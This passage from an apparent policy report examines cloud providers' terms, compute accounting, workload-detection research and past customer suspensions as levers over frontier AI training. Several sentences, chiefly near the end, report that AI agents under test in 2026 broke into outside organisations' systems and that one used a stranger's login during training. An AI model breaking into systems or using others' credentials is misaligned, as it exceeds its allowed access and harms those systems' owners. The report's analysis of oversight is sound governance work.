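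Microsoft's equivalent is narrower. It covers only models that resemble Microsoft's own AI services, and Microsoft makes exceptions for some of the models it sells through Foundry. Using Microsoft's AI to generate training examples for a model that predicts crop diseases would probably be allowed, unless Microsoft sold a similar service.

An archived version of Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) went further and banned using the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". The ban covered more than training data, so on a literal reading, a student who asked Google's chatbot to find a bug in training code would have broken it. But the terms applied only to Google services that referred to them, and they covered generative AI rather than rented servers.

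Microsoft's general acceptable-use policy contains the competition clause most likely to affect raw compute. The clause bars customers from using any online service "to replicate product functionality". If the 100,000-chip run were on Azure and its model would compete with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft could try to argue that the run breached this clause.

Microsoft probably didn't intend that reading. The same terms regulate how customers who sell products that compete with Microsoft's online services may publish performance comparisons, so Microsoft evidently expects some of its customers to be competitors, and Anthropic is one. The more natural reading is that customers may not use a Microsoft product to copy that product. Even on the broad reading, the clause would have nothing to do with safety, because it would prohibit a harmless imitation of Copilot and allow a dangerous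 model that resembled no Microsoft product.

### Why providers wrote the rules this way

The policies don't explain why they leave out training. The contracts document some practices that help explain the omission, but the link between the two is mostly an inference.

The history of the cloud business is probably part of the reason. The AWS acceptable-use policy covers spam, abusive content and attacks on networks, and it has a process for reporting abuse. These are the usual problems of a company that hosts websites and email, which is good evidence that the policy grew out of that business. But history can't be the whole explanation, because providers do revise their rules. AWS tightened its mining clause sometime between August 2025 and May 2026, when the industry was well aware of frontier AI, and still added no general rule on training runs.

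Providers have also written their contracts to leave responsibility with the customer. AWS makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions and actions based on its AI services. Microsoft makes customers solely responsible for the AI agents they create. Customers must also cover Microsoft's losses from a high-risk use, without a cap, even if someone claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

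A rule on training could weaken this arrangement. If Microsoft reviewed a developer's safety plan and approved the run, it might find it harder to argue after an accident that the model was solely the developer's responsibility. No provider gives this reason in its policies, but a cautious company lawyer would probably raise it.

Another likely reason is that most harm from a model, such as an unfair loan denial or a malware attack, occurs when somebody uses it. The providers' AI rules mostly concern applications, outputs and decisions. This approach is reasonable for a hiring tool but works less well for a frontier model. Thieves could steal the model before its release, the developer could use it internally for months, or it could attack outside systems during training or testing, as some AI agents did in 2026.

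AWS's documentation promises confidentiality, so AWS wouldn't normally learn what a new model can do, which makes a capability rule awkward to enforce. That explains why AWS doesn't inspect training runs, but it could still require developers to report their test results.

Neutrality between customers may be a bigger obstacle. AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or data about that customer's use of the service, to compete with the customer. A rule on dangerous capabilities would require Amazon to learn about a rival's unreleased model and then decide whether the rival could continue. The link between this promise and the lack of a training rule is an inference.

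Liability and neutrality probably matter more today than the policies' origins in web hosting. A provider could easily fix an outdated policy by adding a paragraph, but it would have much more difficulty approving its competitors' training runs without taking on some of the blame when one went wrong.

### The provider's own models

Even a well-drafted clause on training would bind only the provider's customers. When Amazon trains a Nova model on its own machines, there is no outside customer for the AWS Customer Agreement to bind. One Amazon company could sign a contract with another, but the same parent would decide whether to enforce it.

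Only one sentence in AWS's Responsible AI Policy covers AI development. In it, AWS says it is committed to developing safe, fair and accurate AI, but it attaches no test or penalty to that commitment.

Google's Gemini, Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's own models are instead covered by safety frameworks that each company wrote for itself. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies pledged to publish such frameworks. The frameworks were voluntary when the companies published them, and this report describes the 2025 versions.

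Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. They cover areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google tests its models for signs that they are approaching a level. When a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights and a review of whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

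Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets thresholds in much the same areas. Amazon commits to testing its most capable models against these thresholds and to not releasing a model that crosses one until the model has suitable safeguards.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework rates models from low to critical risk in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Models rated high or critical need further review and safeguards before Microsoft deploys them. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough.

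If Microsoft did the 100,000-chip run itself, its framework would call for tests of whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, and possibly for a pause. If a customer did the same run on Azure, Microsoft's published policies would require neither, though the customer might have its own safety framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

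## What can a provider see of a customer's training run?

If a cloud provider did write a rule on training, it would still have to notice when a customer broke it. Providers know who rents their machines, how many they rent and for how long. They know much less about what the machines compute, because they have promised not to look at customers' code and data. AWS has also built servers that it says its own staff can't look inside.

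### What the provider knows from ordinary business

Providers collect most of their information to bill customers, keep machines running and catch fraud. The table draws on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), which studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and included six interviews with such companies.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it shows about a training run |
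|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is probably behind it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The largest run the customer could have done |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the machines are working on one job |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | How much computing the customer actually did |
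| Contents | Code, training data, settings | Not normally | What the customer is building |

Customer details are the least reliable of these records because a small customer can give a false name. This hardly matters with a frontier developer, since a provider knows who signed a contract worth billions of dollars. Billing records are much harder to falsify because the provider creates them.

The measurements can also suggest what kind of work a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service exchanges messages with its users over the internet all day. Some of the companies that Heim and colleagues interviewed already used such measurements to understand customers' work and run their services more efficiently.

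A provider probably also learns a good deal from talking with the customer. A company that orders 100,000 connected chips has to discuss delivery dates and networking, and the provider would likely ask what the chips are for. Business records can also support a formal inquiry, as they did when Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its cloud.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates providers' billing and usage records as a monitoring tool that is ready to use today. The records' main weakness is that each provider has them only for its own machines. None of Anthropic's suppliers can work out Anthropic's total compute use from the supplier's own records, and a training run spread over several providers would look smaller to each of them than it was.

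### What the provider does not inspect

Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises in its Customer Agreement not to access customers' content without a service or legal reason, and it has also tried to make access technically impossible. Its EC2 servers run on the Nitro System, hardware and software that separate the customer's work from the provider's controls. According to AWS documentation, nobody can log in to the underlying machine, read the memory of a customer's virtual server or open its encrypted storage. Staff doing maintenance must use a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and which give them no customer data.

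AWS makes the same claim about AI chips. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to a GPU (the most common type of AI chip) or another AI accelerator. In slides on confidential computing, AWS (2026) repeated that the design covers AI accelerators and added that its Service Terms contain the restrictions on staff access.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to check the system's design. AWS reported that NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine the security claims. The review is good evidence about how AWS designed the system, but it can't establish that every server in every data centre matches the design.

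If the developer from the earlier example did its 100,000-chip run on EC2, AWS staff therefore couldn't read its code, data or model weights. The contract lets AWS access this material to comply with a binding legal order, but an order wouldn't by itself give AWS a way to read the memory of a running server. AWS could presumably redesign the system, though it would have to explain the change to the banks and hospitals that had relied on the old design.

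Google's terms give it more room to investigate, but Heim and colleagues describe providers across the industry as normally reluctant to look at customer data. Providers access it without permission only when they need to keep the machines working or the law compels them, and they commonly audit which employees have done so.

A developer could also, in principle, choose to prove to its provider that it had run a particular safety test, without handing over the model. It would use a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce proof about the software running in it. Many modern AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have one. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and that methods for checking training runs were less advanced than those for checking finished models. The approach also depends on the customer's cooperation,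 so it suits a developer that wants to demonstrate compliance better than a provider that suspects a breach.

### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done without looking at any content. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

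Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The earlier example assumed 400 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the sum is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The provider knows from its bills how many chips the customer used and for how long, and it can look up the chips' peak speed. It has to guess the utilisation unless it measures how busy the chips are, but a wrong guess doesn't change the estimate much. Utilisation of 30% would give about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and 50% would give about 3.9 × 10²⁶. Even 100%, which is impossible, would give 7.8 × 10²⁶, so the provider can calculate an upper limit from the bill and the peak speed without measuring utilisation.

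In a rougher example, Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 H100 chips would need 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so they seem to have assumed slower chips or allowed a generous margin. A difference of that size would matter only for a run close to a compute threshold.

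The 100,000-chip run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without needing to see the customer's code or data. The run would use 216 million chip-hours, so a provider using this method would be very unlikely to miss it. Whether the provider would then have to tell anyone depends on the law.

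A provider with access to machine measurements can use them in place of some of the assumptions. It can record how busy each chip's cores are, how long they stay busy and how much data moves through memory. Power use also helps, but it isn't exactly proportional to the amount of computing, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip.

Either method gives an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model. The customer might have trained one very large model or ten smaller ones, or spent half the time answering users' questions. A supplier that knew only the total for Anthropic's shared pool of machines, for example, couldn't tell how much had gone into the next Claude. Network records would narrow this down, because machines that can't communicate quickly are unlikely to be sharing a large training run.

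The total also doesn't show the purpose of the run, which a provider needs to know to apply its ban on illegal use, and it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems increasingly gain abilities from sources other than larger training runs. In one case they cite, a small Qwen3 model matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model after researchers let it use more compute per answer. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. A provider that flagged only the biggest runs would miss models that became dangerous in these ways.

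A provider also cannot infer a developer's safeguards from the size of its training run. Two developers could each use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one might test its model for weapons knowledge every week while the other never did. An estimate of a run's size is useful mainly for deciding which customers to question.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried to use machine measurements to identify what kind of job a computer is running, which they call workload classification. This can work without access to code because training uses power in a regular cycle. The chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. In large runs, this cycle repeats about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A chatbot service's power use is less regular because it depends on when people send requests and how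 long the answers are.

In an early public test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released measurements from 3,430 labelled jobs on a research cluster. They gave simple machine-learning programs one-minute samples of seven measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use. The best program correctly identified the type of neural network, out of 26 types, about 93% of the time. Most of the programs did worse on the first minute of a job, possibly because different models load their data in similar ways.

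Later work on the same data reached 95% accuracy, which Ansari presents as accuracy in identifying AI training. This seems to be a misreading, because the labelled jobs were all training jobs. The programs learned to tell one kind of training from another, rather than to tell training from other workloads such as a chatbot service or a weather forecast.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a provider could use basic GPU readings to tell training from other work. They made about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. The runs included training, answering requests with finished models, and non-AI work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They recorded nine readings every second, all of which the chips provide without slowing down the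 job. Their classifier used half-minute samples of these readings and correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers built it with data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on ordinary jobs. It did much worse when built with data from a single GPU model, and a version built on a consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Detection was also less reliable when the researchers disguised the training.

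The false-alarm rate was 3.06%, so most alarms could be false if training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs. The classifier would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. The problem is smaller for frontier training, because the provider can first rule out customers who rent too few chips for it.

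*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. The customer declares what it will run, an inspector records the electric current the chip draws during that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. On one H200 chip, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second samples while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. It sounded an alarm only if three out of five successive samples were flagged, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

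One false alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate. But if the rate it implies held across 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, the provider would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

The method also requires a complete declaration. When Kimpson left the reading of users' prompts out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every sample of that legitimate work. Cloud customers update their software often, so their providers would probably have to keep making new recordings.

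Measuring the power use of a whole building would require far fewer instruments. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's power use and looked for the regular cycle of a training run. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of observations without a main training run. At that rate, a data centre that treated each observation separately would get about three false alarms a day. Other work that repeats at a similar pace can also trigger the detector. A few months earlier, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so the simulation is a useful start, but the method still needs testing on a real data centre.

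It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a commercial cloud. None of the experiments measured a training run on tens of thousands of chips. The MIT cluster had 448 GPUs, Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight, and Kimpson used one. Heim and colleagues add that researchers usually run the test jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of machine, whereas real customers are much more varied.

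A cloud provider may not get the measurements that a laboratory researcher can read directly off the chip. Many clouds use virtualisation, which divides a physical machine into separate virtual ones for different customers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that virtualisation hides low-level readings about how customers use the hardware. The provider might therefore need the customer's permission, or extra equipment, to collect them.

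Even a perfect classifier would add little to what providers know about the best-known developers. Amazon already knows, without measuring power use, that Anthropic trains models. Classification would help more with an unfamiliar customer that rented a huge cluster for, say, climate research and then trained a language model on it. The provider could ask why the work didn't match the description, but current acceptable-use policies wouldn't normally prohibit the training itself.

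### How monitoring works on managed AI services

Providers can see much more when a customer uses a managed AI service. The provider runs the model, so prompts and answers pass through the provider's system, where software can screen them for abuse.

In May 2025, Google Cloud described using automated classifiers to detect possible policy breaches on Vertex AI, its platform for building with AI models. Suppose a customer runs a study app for chemistry students, and one user repeatedly asks how to make a nerve agent. If the classifiers flag the requests, Google may store the prompts for up to 30 days in the region the customer chose for its data. Google uses the prompts only to investigate the possible breach and doesn't train models on them.

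Authorised Google employees may then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. The customer might reply that it has blocked the user from its app. If the customer ignores Google, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Google may suspend or end the customer's access to Vertex AI or to all of Google Cloud.

The monitoring process that Google described applied only to its own large language models, although Vertex AI also offers other companies' models. Customers could also ask for an exemption, and if Google approved it, none of their prompts would be stored. A hospital or law firm might have good reasons to ask, but Google would then have less evidence if somebody misused the account.

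If the owner of the study app ran an openly available model on ordinary rented servers, Google's classifiers would not screen the student's questions. A frontier training run on raw compute also avoids this kind of screening because it sends no prompts through the provider's AI service.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider whether providers could extend content monitoring to rented hardware. They suggest that on a managed service, software could keep and inspect some records only when a highly accurate classifier detected a specific danger, such as work on a pathogen. If the customer's computing use jumped at the same time, the case for a closer look would be stronger, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason for both.

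One group of researchers thinks that monitoring content when customers run their own models on rented machines might require advances in confidential computing, which includes techniques such as trusted execution environments. Even with those advances, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Some of them work for a company that sells cloud services, so they may know the obstacles unusually well, but their employer would also have to pay for the monitoring and explain it to customers.

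## When have providers cut a customer off?

Cloud providers see little of what their customers do, but they sometimes cut one off, usually after a journalist or a member of the public tells them about a problem. Four cases have enough documentation to compare. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in 2021. OctoML, a smaller company that sold computing for AI, dropped the image-model site Civitai in 2023. Amazon looked into the AI search company Perplexity in 2024 but apparently kept it as a customer, and in 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli military. None of these cases was about training a powerful model, so they are mainly evidence about what makes a provider act.

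### Amazon and Parler

Parler called itself a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. It had rented AWS servers since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) summarizes both sides of the dispute. AWS said it had received reports that Parler was leaving up posts that encouraged violence, and that it had raised this with Parler repeatedly over several weeks. Parler said AWS knew the company was working on the problem and had even seemed keen to expand the relationship.

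On 6 January, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and, according to Parler, Twitter users then moved to its service in large numbers. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler to say that it would suspend Parler's account late the following night. AWS said that Parler had no effective process for complying with its terms and posed a risk to public safety. AWS then suspended the account, and Parler went offline.

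AWS relied on its acceptable-use policy, which was much broader then than it is now. The policy banned activities that "may be harmful to others, our operations or reputation" and content that was "otherwise objectionable". AWS hardly needed such broad wording against Parler, which didn't deny that some posts broke the policy and admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

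AWS replaced that policy in July 2021, about six months after the Parler suspension, and the current version has no general ban on harmful or objectionable activity. Posts that incite violence would still breach it, but training a dangerous model normally wouldn't. The old ban would have been the most useful clause against a frontier developer, because it could arguably have covered such training on the grounds that the model "may be harmful to others".

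Parler sued on 11 January, claiming that AWS had conspired with Twitter against a competitor, broken the contract and interfered with its business. For the contract claim, Parler relied on a clause that gave it 30 days to fix a material breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right as soon as Parler was in breach, so the 30 days gave Parler no protection.

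The conspiracy claim was also weak, because Parler had no evidence of any agreement between AWS and Twitter. AWS couldn't have suspended Twitter for similar posts, because it didn't yet host Twitter's main service. On 21 January, the judge refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. She noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of its loss, and she rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts.

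The court made this preliminary ruling before either side had to hand over evidence. Parler withdrew the federal suit in March. It filed another for defamation and breach of contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Parler drops antitrust lawsuit against Amazon and sues for defamation*. The Chronicle later reported that Judge Rothstein had sent the new suit back to a state court.

By the day of the ruling, Parler was online again as a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). PYMNTS reported that Parler returned with a new host, SkySilk, in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension.

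The ruling suggests that a provider can quickly enforce its standard terms against a customer that is clearly in breach. A frontier developer would probably be harder to remove, because it would dispute the breach and might have negotiated a contract without the clause on which Parler lost.

### OctoML and Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. In 2023 its users could also generate images on the site. OctoML ran the models for them through its OctoAI service, on servers it rented from AWS. Because OctoML handled the prompts and images directly, it could see what Civitai's users were making.

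On 5 December 2023, the news site 404 Media published a report on OctoML's work with Civitai, based on leaked OctoML documents. A co-founder had written that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography", and users had also made sexual images of real people without their consent. OctoML's staff had discussed this, but 404 Media reported that the company decided to keep working with Civitai. According to a copied social-media thread, apparently by a 404 Media reporter, OctoML also decided to stop promoting the relationship and left Civitai's name out of a case study for "PR reasons".

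OctoML changed its mind within days of the story becoming public. It first added a filter that blocked sexual images, then ended its relationship with Civitai. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* dates the final decision to the Saturday after the report, 9 December. OctoML said only that the decision fitted its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI". It cited no clause, so outsiders can't tell whether it accused Civitai of breaking a rule or used a right to leave.

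Civitai also changed its own site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a block on prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but sexual images of other celebrities still got through. Civitai automatically applied a small add-on to its models to stop them from depicting children in response to sexual prompts. It introduced both measures on the day of the exposé, before OctoML left, so publicity probably explains them better than the loss of a supplier.

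That loss didn't look very serious. By Saturday morning, Civitai had told users that it had found a potential replacement and that sexual images might return "as soon as tomorrow". A company that only needs somebody to run existing image models can choose from many suppliers.

Civitai was more vulnerable to the companies that handled its payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that in May 2025 Civitai lost its credit-card processor and had to stop selling memberships and the site's currency by card. That month Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to both new laws and pressure from payment processors. Still, a supplier has more influence over a customer that can't easily replace it.

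The images came from AWS's servers and may have breached its ban on content that promotes child sexual exploitation. Neither 404 Media's follow-up nor Engadget's article mentions any action by AWS. When one company resells another's computing power, the owner of the machines may know nothing about the final customer.

### Amazon and Perplexity

In June 2024, the magazine WIRED reported that Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, was collecting text from sites that had forbidden it. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. RetailWire's *Amazon Investigates Perplexity AI Web Scraping Allegations* (2024) notes that compliance is voluntary, though reputable operators have generally respected these files since the 1990s. WIRED's publisher had blocked Perplexity's bot, but the bot still regularly copied WIRED's articles, according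 to The Decoder's summary of the investigation.

Perplexity used AWS servers, so WIRED took its findings to Amazon. *Amazon is reviewing reports that Perplexity AI is scraping online news content* (Hadero, 2024) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who confirmed that the company was assessing the findings. She said that AWS's terms prohibit "abusive and illegal activities" and that AWS routinely asks customers about reports of abuse. Perplexity said it had checked its services and found no violation of those terms.

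It isn't obvious which rule Perplexity would have broken. The AWS acceptable-use policy doesn't mention robots.txt, although The Decoder says that cloud providers such as Amazon require customers to respect it. AWS could have argued that the scraping violated publishers' rights or disrupted their websites, but either argument would have needed more evidence than a bot ignoring a voluntary standard.

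Amazon doesn't appear to have announced a result, and Perplexity remained an AWS customer. *Microsoft signs $750 million Azure cloud deal with AI firm Perplexity* (Ford and Day, January 2026) quoted Perplexity as saying that AWS was still its preferred cloud provider. Perplexity's chief executive had said two months earlier that the company had committed "hundreds of millions" to AWS. The new Azure contract gave Perplexity a second large supplier.

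By that time Amazon had a separate dispute with Perplexity. In November 2025 it sued to stop Perplexity's AI tools from shopping on Amazon's website for customers. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud and won a temporary order in March 2026. Amazon could instead have given notice to end Perplexity's cloud account, unless Perplexity had negotiated protection against that. It sued as a retailer and kept selling Perplexity computing power at least until January. This is mildly reassuring for customers who fear that Amazon would use its cloud contracts to win other disputes, but less encouraging for anyone who hopes that providers will discipline AI companies.

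### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports that The Guardian investigated with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

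Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. It said its standard terms prohibited this type of use, but it didn't identify a clause. The general acceptable-use policy has no specific rule on surveillance, so Microsoft probably relied on the bans on illegal use and on violating the rights of others. Its code of conduct for AI services, which does cover surveillance, may have applied to the unit's AI tools.

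On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled the unit's access to certain cloud storage and AI services. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said the review had found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's story. The evidence concerned the defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Smith said Microsoft did not look at the ministry's content during the review. The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These could show that the customer was storing a lot of data in a particular country, but not that the data consisted of intercepted phone calls. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft therefore acted on both its own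 records and other people's testimony.

A provider could investigate a training run in the same way if a whistleblower from the developer supplied information missing from the provider's own records. The provider wouldn't need to break its privacy promises, but it would depend on somebody coming forward.

The action was also limited. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. In a Verge article that TechYes appears to have copied, the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid said the vast majority of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained in place. The unit, known as Unit 8200, may also have had an alternative, because intelligence sources said it planned to move the data to AWS, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded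 to The Guardian's request for comment.

### What made the providers act

| Customer | Size | Who raised the alarm | What the provider did | Could the customer move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | 15 million accounts | People who reported posts to AWS | Suspended the whole account | Yes, in about five weeks |
| Civitai | Startup with $5.1 million in funding | 404 Media, using leaked documents | Filtered images, then ended the relationship | Potential replacement within days |
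| Perplexity | Later committed "hundreds of millions" to AWS | WIRED | Made inquiries, with no announced penalty | Yes, but it stayed |
| Israeli military unit | Part of a defence ministry | The Guardian and its partners | Disabled selected services | Reportedly planned to use AWS |

None of these cases became public through the provider's own technical monitoring. OctoML discovered the problem internally but acted only after its discussions had leaked. AWS had been hearing complaints about Parler before the Capitol riot and suspended it within days afterward. Knowing about a problem evidently wasn't enough to make either company act, although AWS could reasonably say that the riot had changed the risk.

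The harms were also fairly easy to explain to the public. Anyone could read a violent post on Parler, and WIRED could test Perplexity with its own articles. The surveillance in the Israeli case was secret, but once sources had described it, readers didn't need technical knowledge to see what was wrong. A half-trained model has usually hurt nobody, and even experts may disagree about whether it will. (The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 at least left victims who could complain.)

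The smaller customers lost all service, while Microsoft disabled only part of a government customer's service and Amazon apparently left Perplexity alone. This fits the suspicion that providers are more lenient with customers who bring in more money, but the cases differed in other ways. Parler admitted hosting content that broke the rules, whereas Perplexity denied any breach and the relevant rule was unclear. Four cases picked because they made the news are also far too few to establish a pattern.

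Cut-offs had less effect when the customer could find another supplier, and all four customers had realistic alternatives. Replacing tens of thousands of connected chips would be harder for a frontier developer than moving a website was for Parler, so a suspension would have more effect but would also be more likely to end in a lawsuit.

### Is there a precedent for frontier training?

No provider in these cases suspended a frontier developer, or refused it capacity, because of how it trained a model. This may still have happened, since a provider can turn a developer away before they sign a contract, and neither company would have much reason to publicise it.

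Amazon told shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that "we have turned down customers whose proposed uses would violate our AUP" (acceptable-use policy). The passage was about facial recognition and other AI services, and it said that Amazon's experts examine proposed uses that might breach the policy. Amazon didn't name the customers or say how many there were, so the claim is hard to check, and nothing in it suggests that any of them wanted to train a frontier model.

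The procedure is still a useful example because a provider that asks about a project before selling the capacity can refuse without interrupting anyone's work. Parler's users, by contrast, lost their service overnight. If a clause on training ever existed, providers could apply it at this stage, while a developer was still negotiating for chips.

Perplexity's case comes closest to AI training, because developers collect much of their training data by scraping websites. But WIRED complained about how Perplexity obtained text, and Perplexity's chief executive told the Associated Press that its engine wasn't "training on anyone else's content". Even if AWS had found a breach, the precedent would have concerned other people's websites, not a model's abilities.

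Microsoft's decision is more relevant to what a provider may restrict. The company withdrew cloud storage as well as AI services because the customer had allegedly used them to harm third parties. A provider can therefore treat such harm as a reason to withdraw basic infrastructure. But a developer training a risky model would object, with some justification, that it hadn't harmed anyone yet.

### The argument over private power

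People who want providers to use this power say a company shouldn't have to assist in serious harm. Smith wrote that Microsoft isn't a government and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The digital-rights group EFF called Microsoft's decision a positive step. It also pressed Google and Amazon to explain how they were keeping their own human-rights promises, and said neither had given a substantive answer.

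*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, includes comments on the ruling from two lawyers who disagree about how much this power should worry people. Goldman defends Amazon. He argues that once AWS knew Parler's users were inciting violence, it faced legal and reputational risks if it did nothing, and that some of those users may have been planning federal crimes. He also argues that AWS had offered Parler a fair alternative, which was to clean up its site.

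His co-author, Venkat, agrees that Parler had a weak case but finds the result unfair. It makes little sense to him that a contract gives 30 days to fix a breach but lets one side ignore that period because of the same breach. He also doubts that AWS treats all its customers alike. He points out that getting a platform to remove content that clearly breaks its rules can be extremely difficult, and he thinks current events and public relations prompted AWS to act against Parler.

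A suspended customer has few ways to object. The US Constitution's protection of free speech restrains governments, not private companies, as the court noted in Parler's case. A customer can sue, but the provider wrote the contract and usually decides whether the customer has broken it. Civitai's users had even less recourse. When a community manager warned them that OctoML's filter would probably block harmless pictures, the site could only give them a link to OctoML's contact form.

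The objection would be stronger if a provider cut off a frontier developer. AWS didn't compete with Parler, and the judge found no sign that it had conspired to help Twitter. A frontier developer that sued Amazon, Google or Microsoft would be suing a competitor. It couldn't simply copy Parler's antitrust claim, which required an agreement between two companies, but it could argue much more plausibly that the provider had acted to hurt a rival.

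Critics mostly object to how providers use this power, and clearer procedures would address much of their objection. A provider could publish a specific rule, apply it to every customer, give reasons for a suspension and let an outsider review the decision. AWS gave Parler reasons, and Microsoft hired an outside law firm, but neither company offered an independent appeal. OctoML published one sentence about responsible AI, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would be right to want more.

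Providers may also enforce their policies too little, especially against customers who pay well. Goldman recalls that AT&T once had a secret contract with a spammer, agreeing to overlook violations of its acceptable-use policy because it wanted the money. It took the spammer offline only when the contract became public. He concludes that a business should never depend on a single supplier with such one-sided rules. Frontier developers that spread their work over several clouds already follow that advice.

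## Did providers act when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Breaking into someone else's computer usually breaches a cloud provider's acceptable-use policy, although training a powerful model normally doesn't. In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into several organisations' systems. One of OpenAI's agents also used a stranger's login details during a training run. Both companies stopped the work themselves, and in describing their responses, neither reported any action by the providers that rent them machines.

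### The incidents

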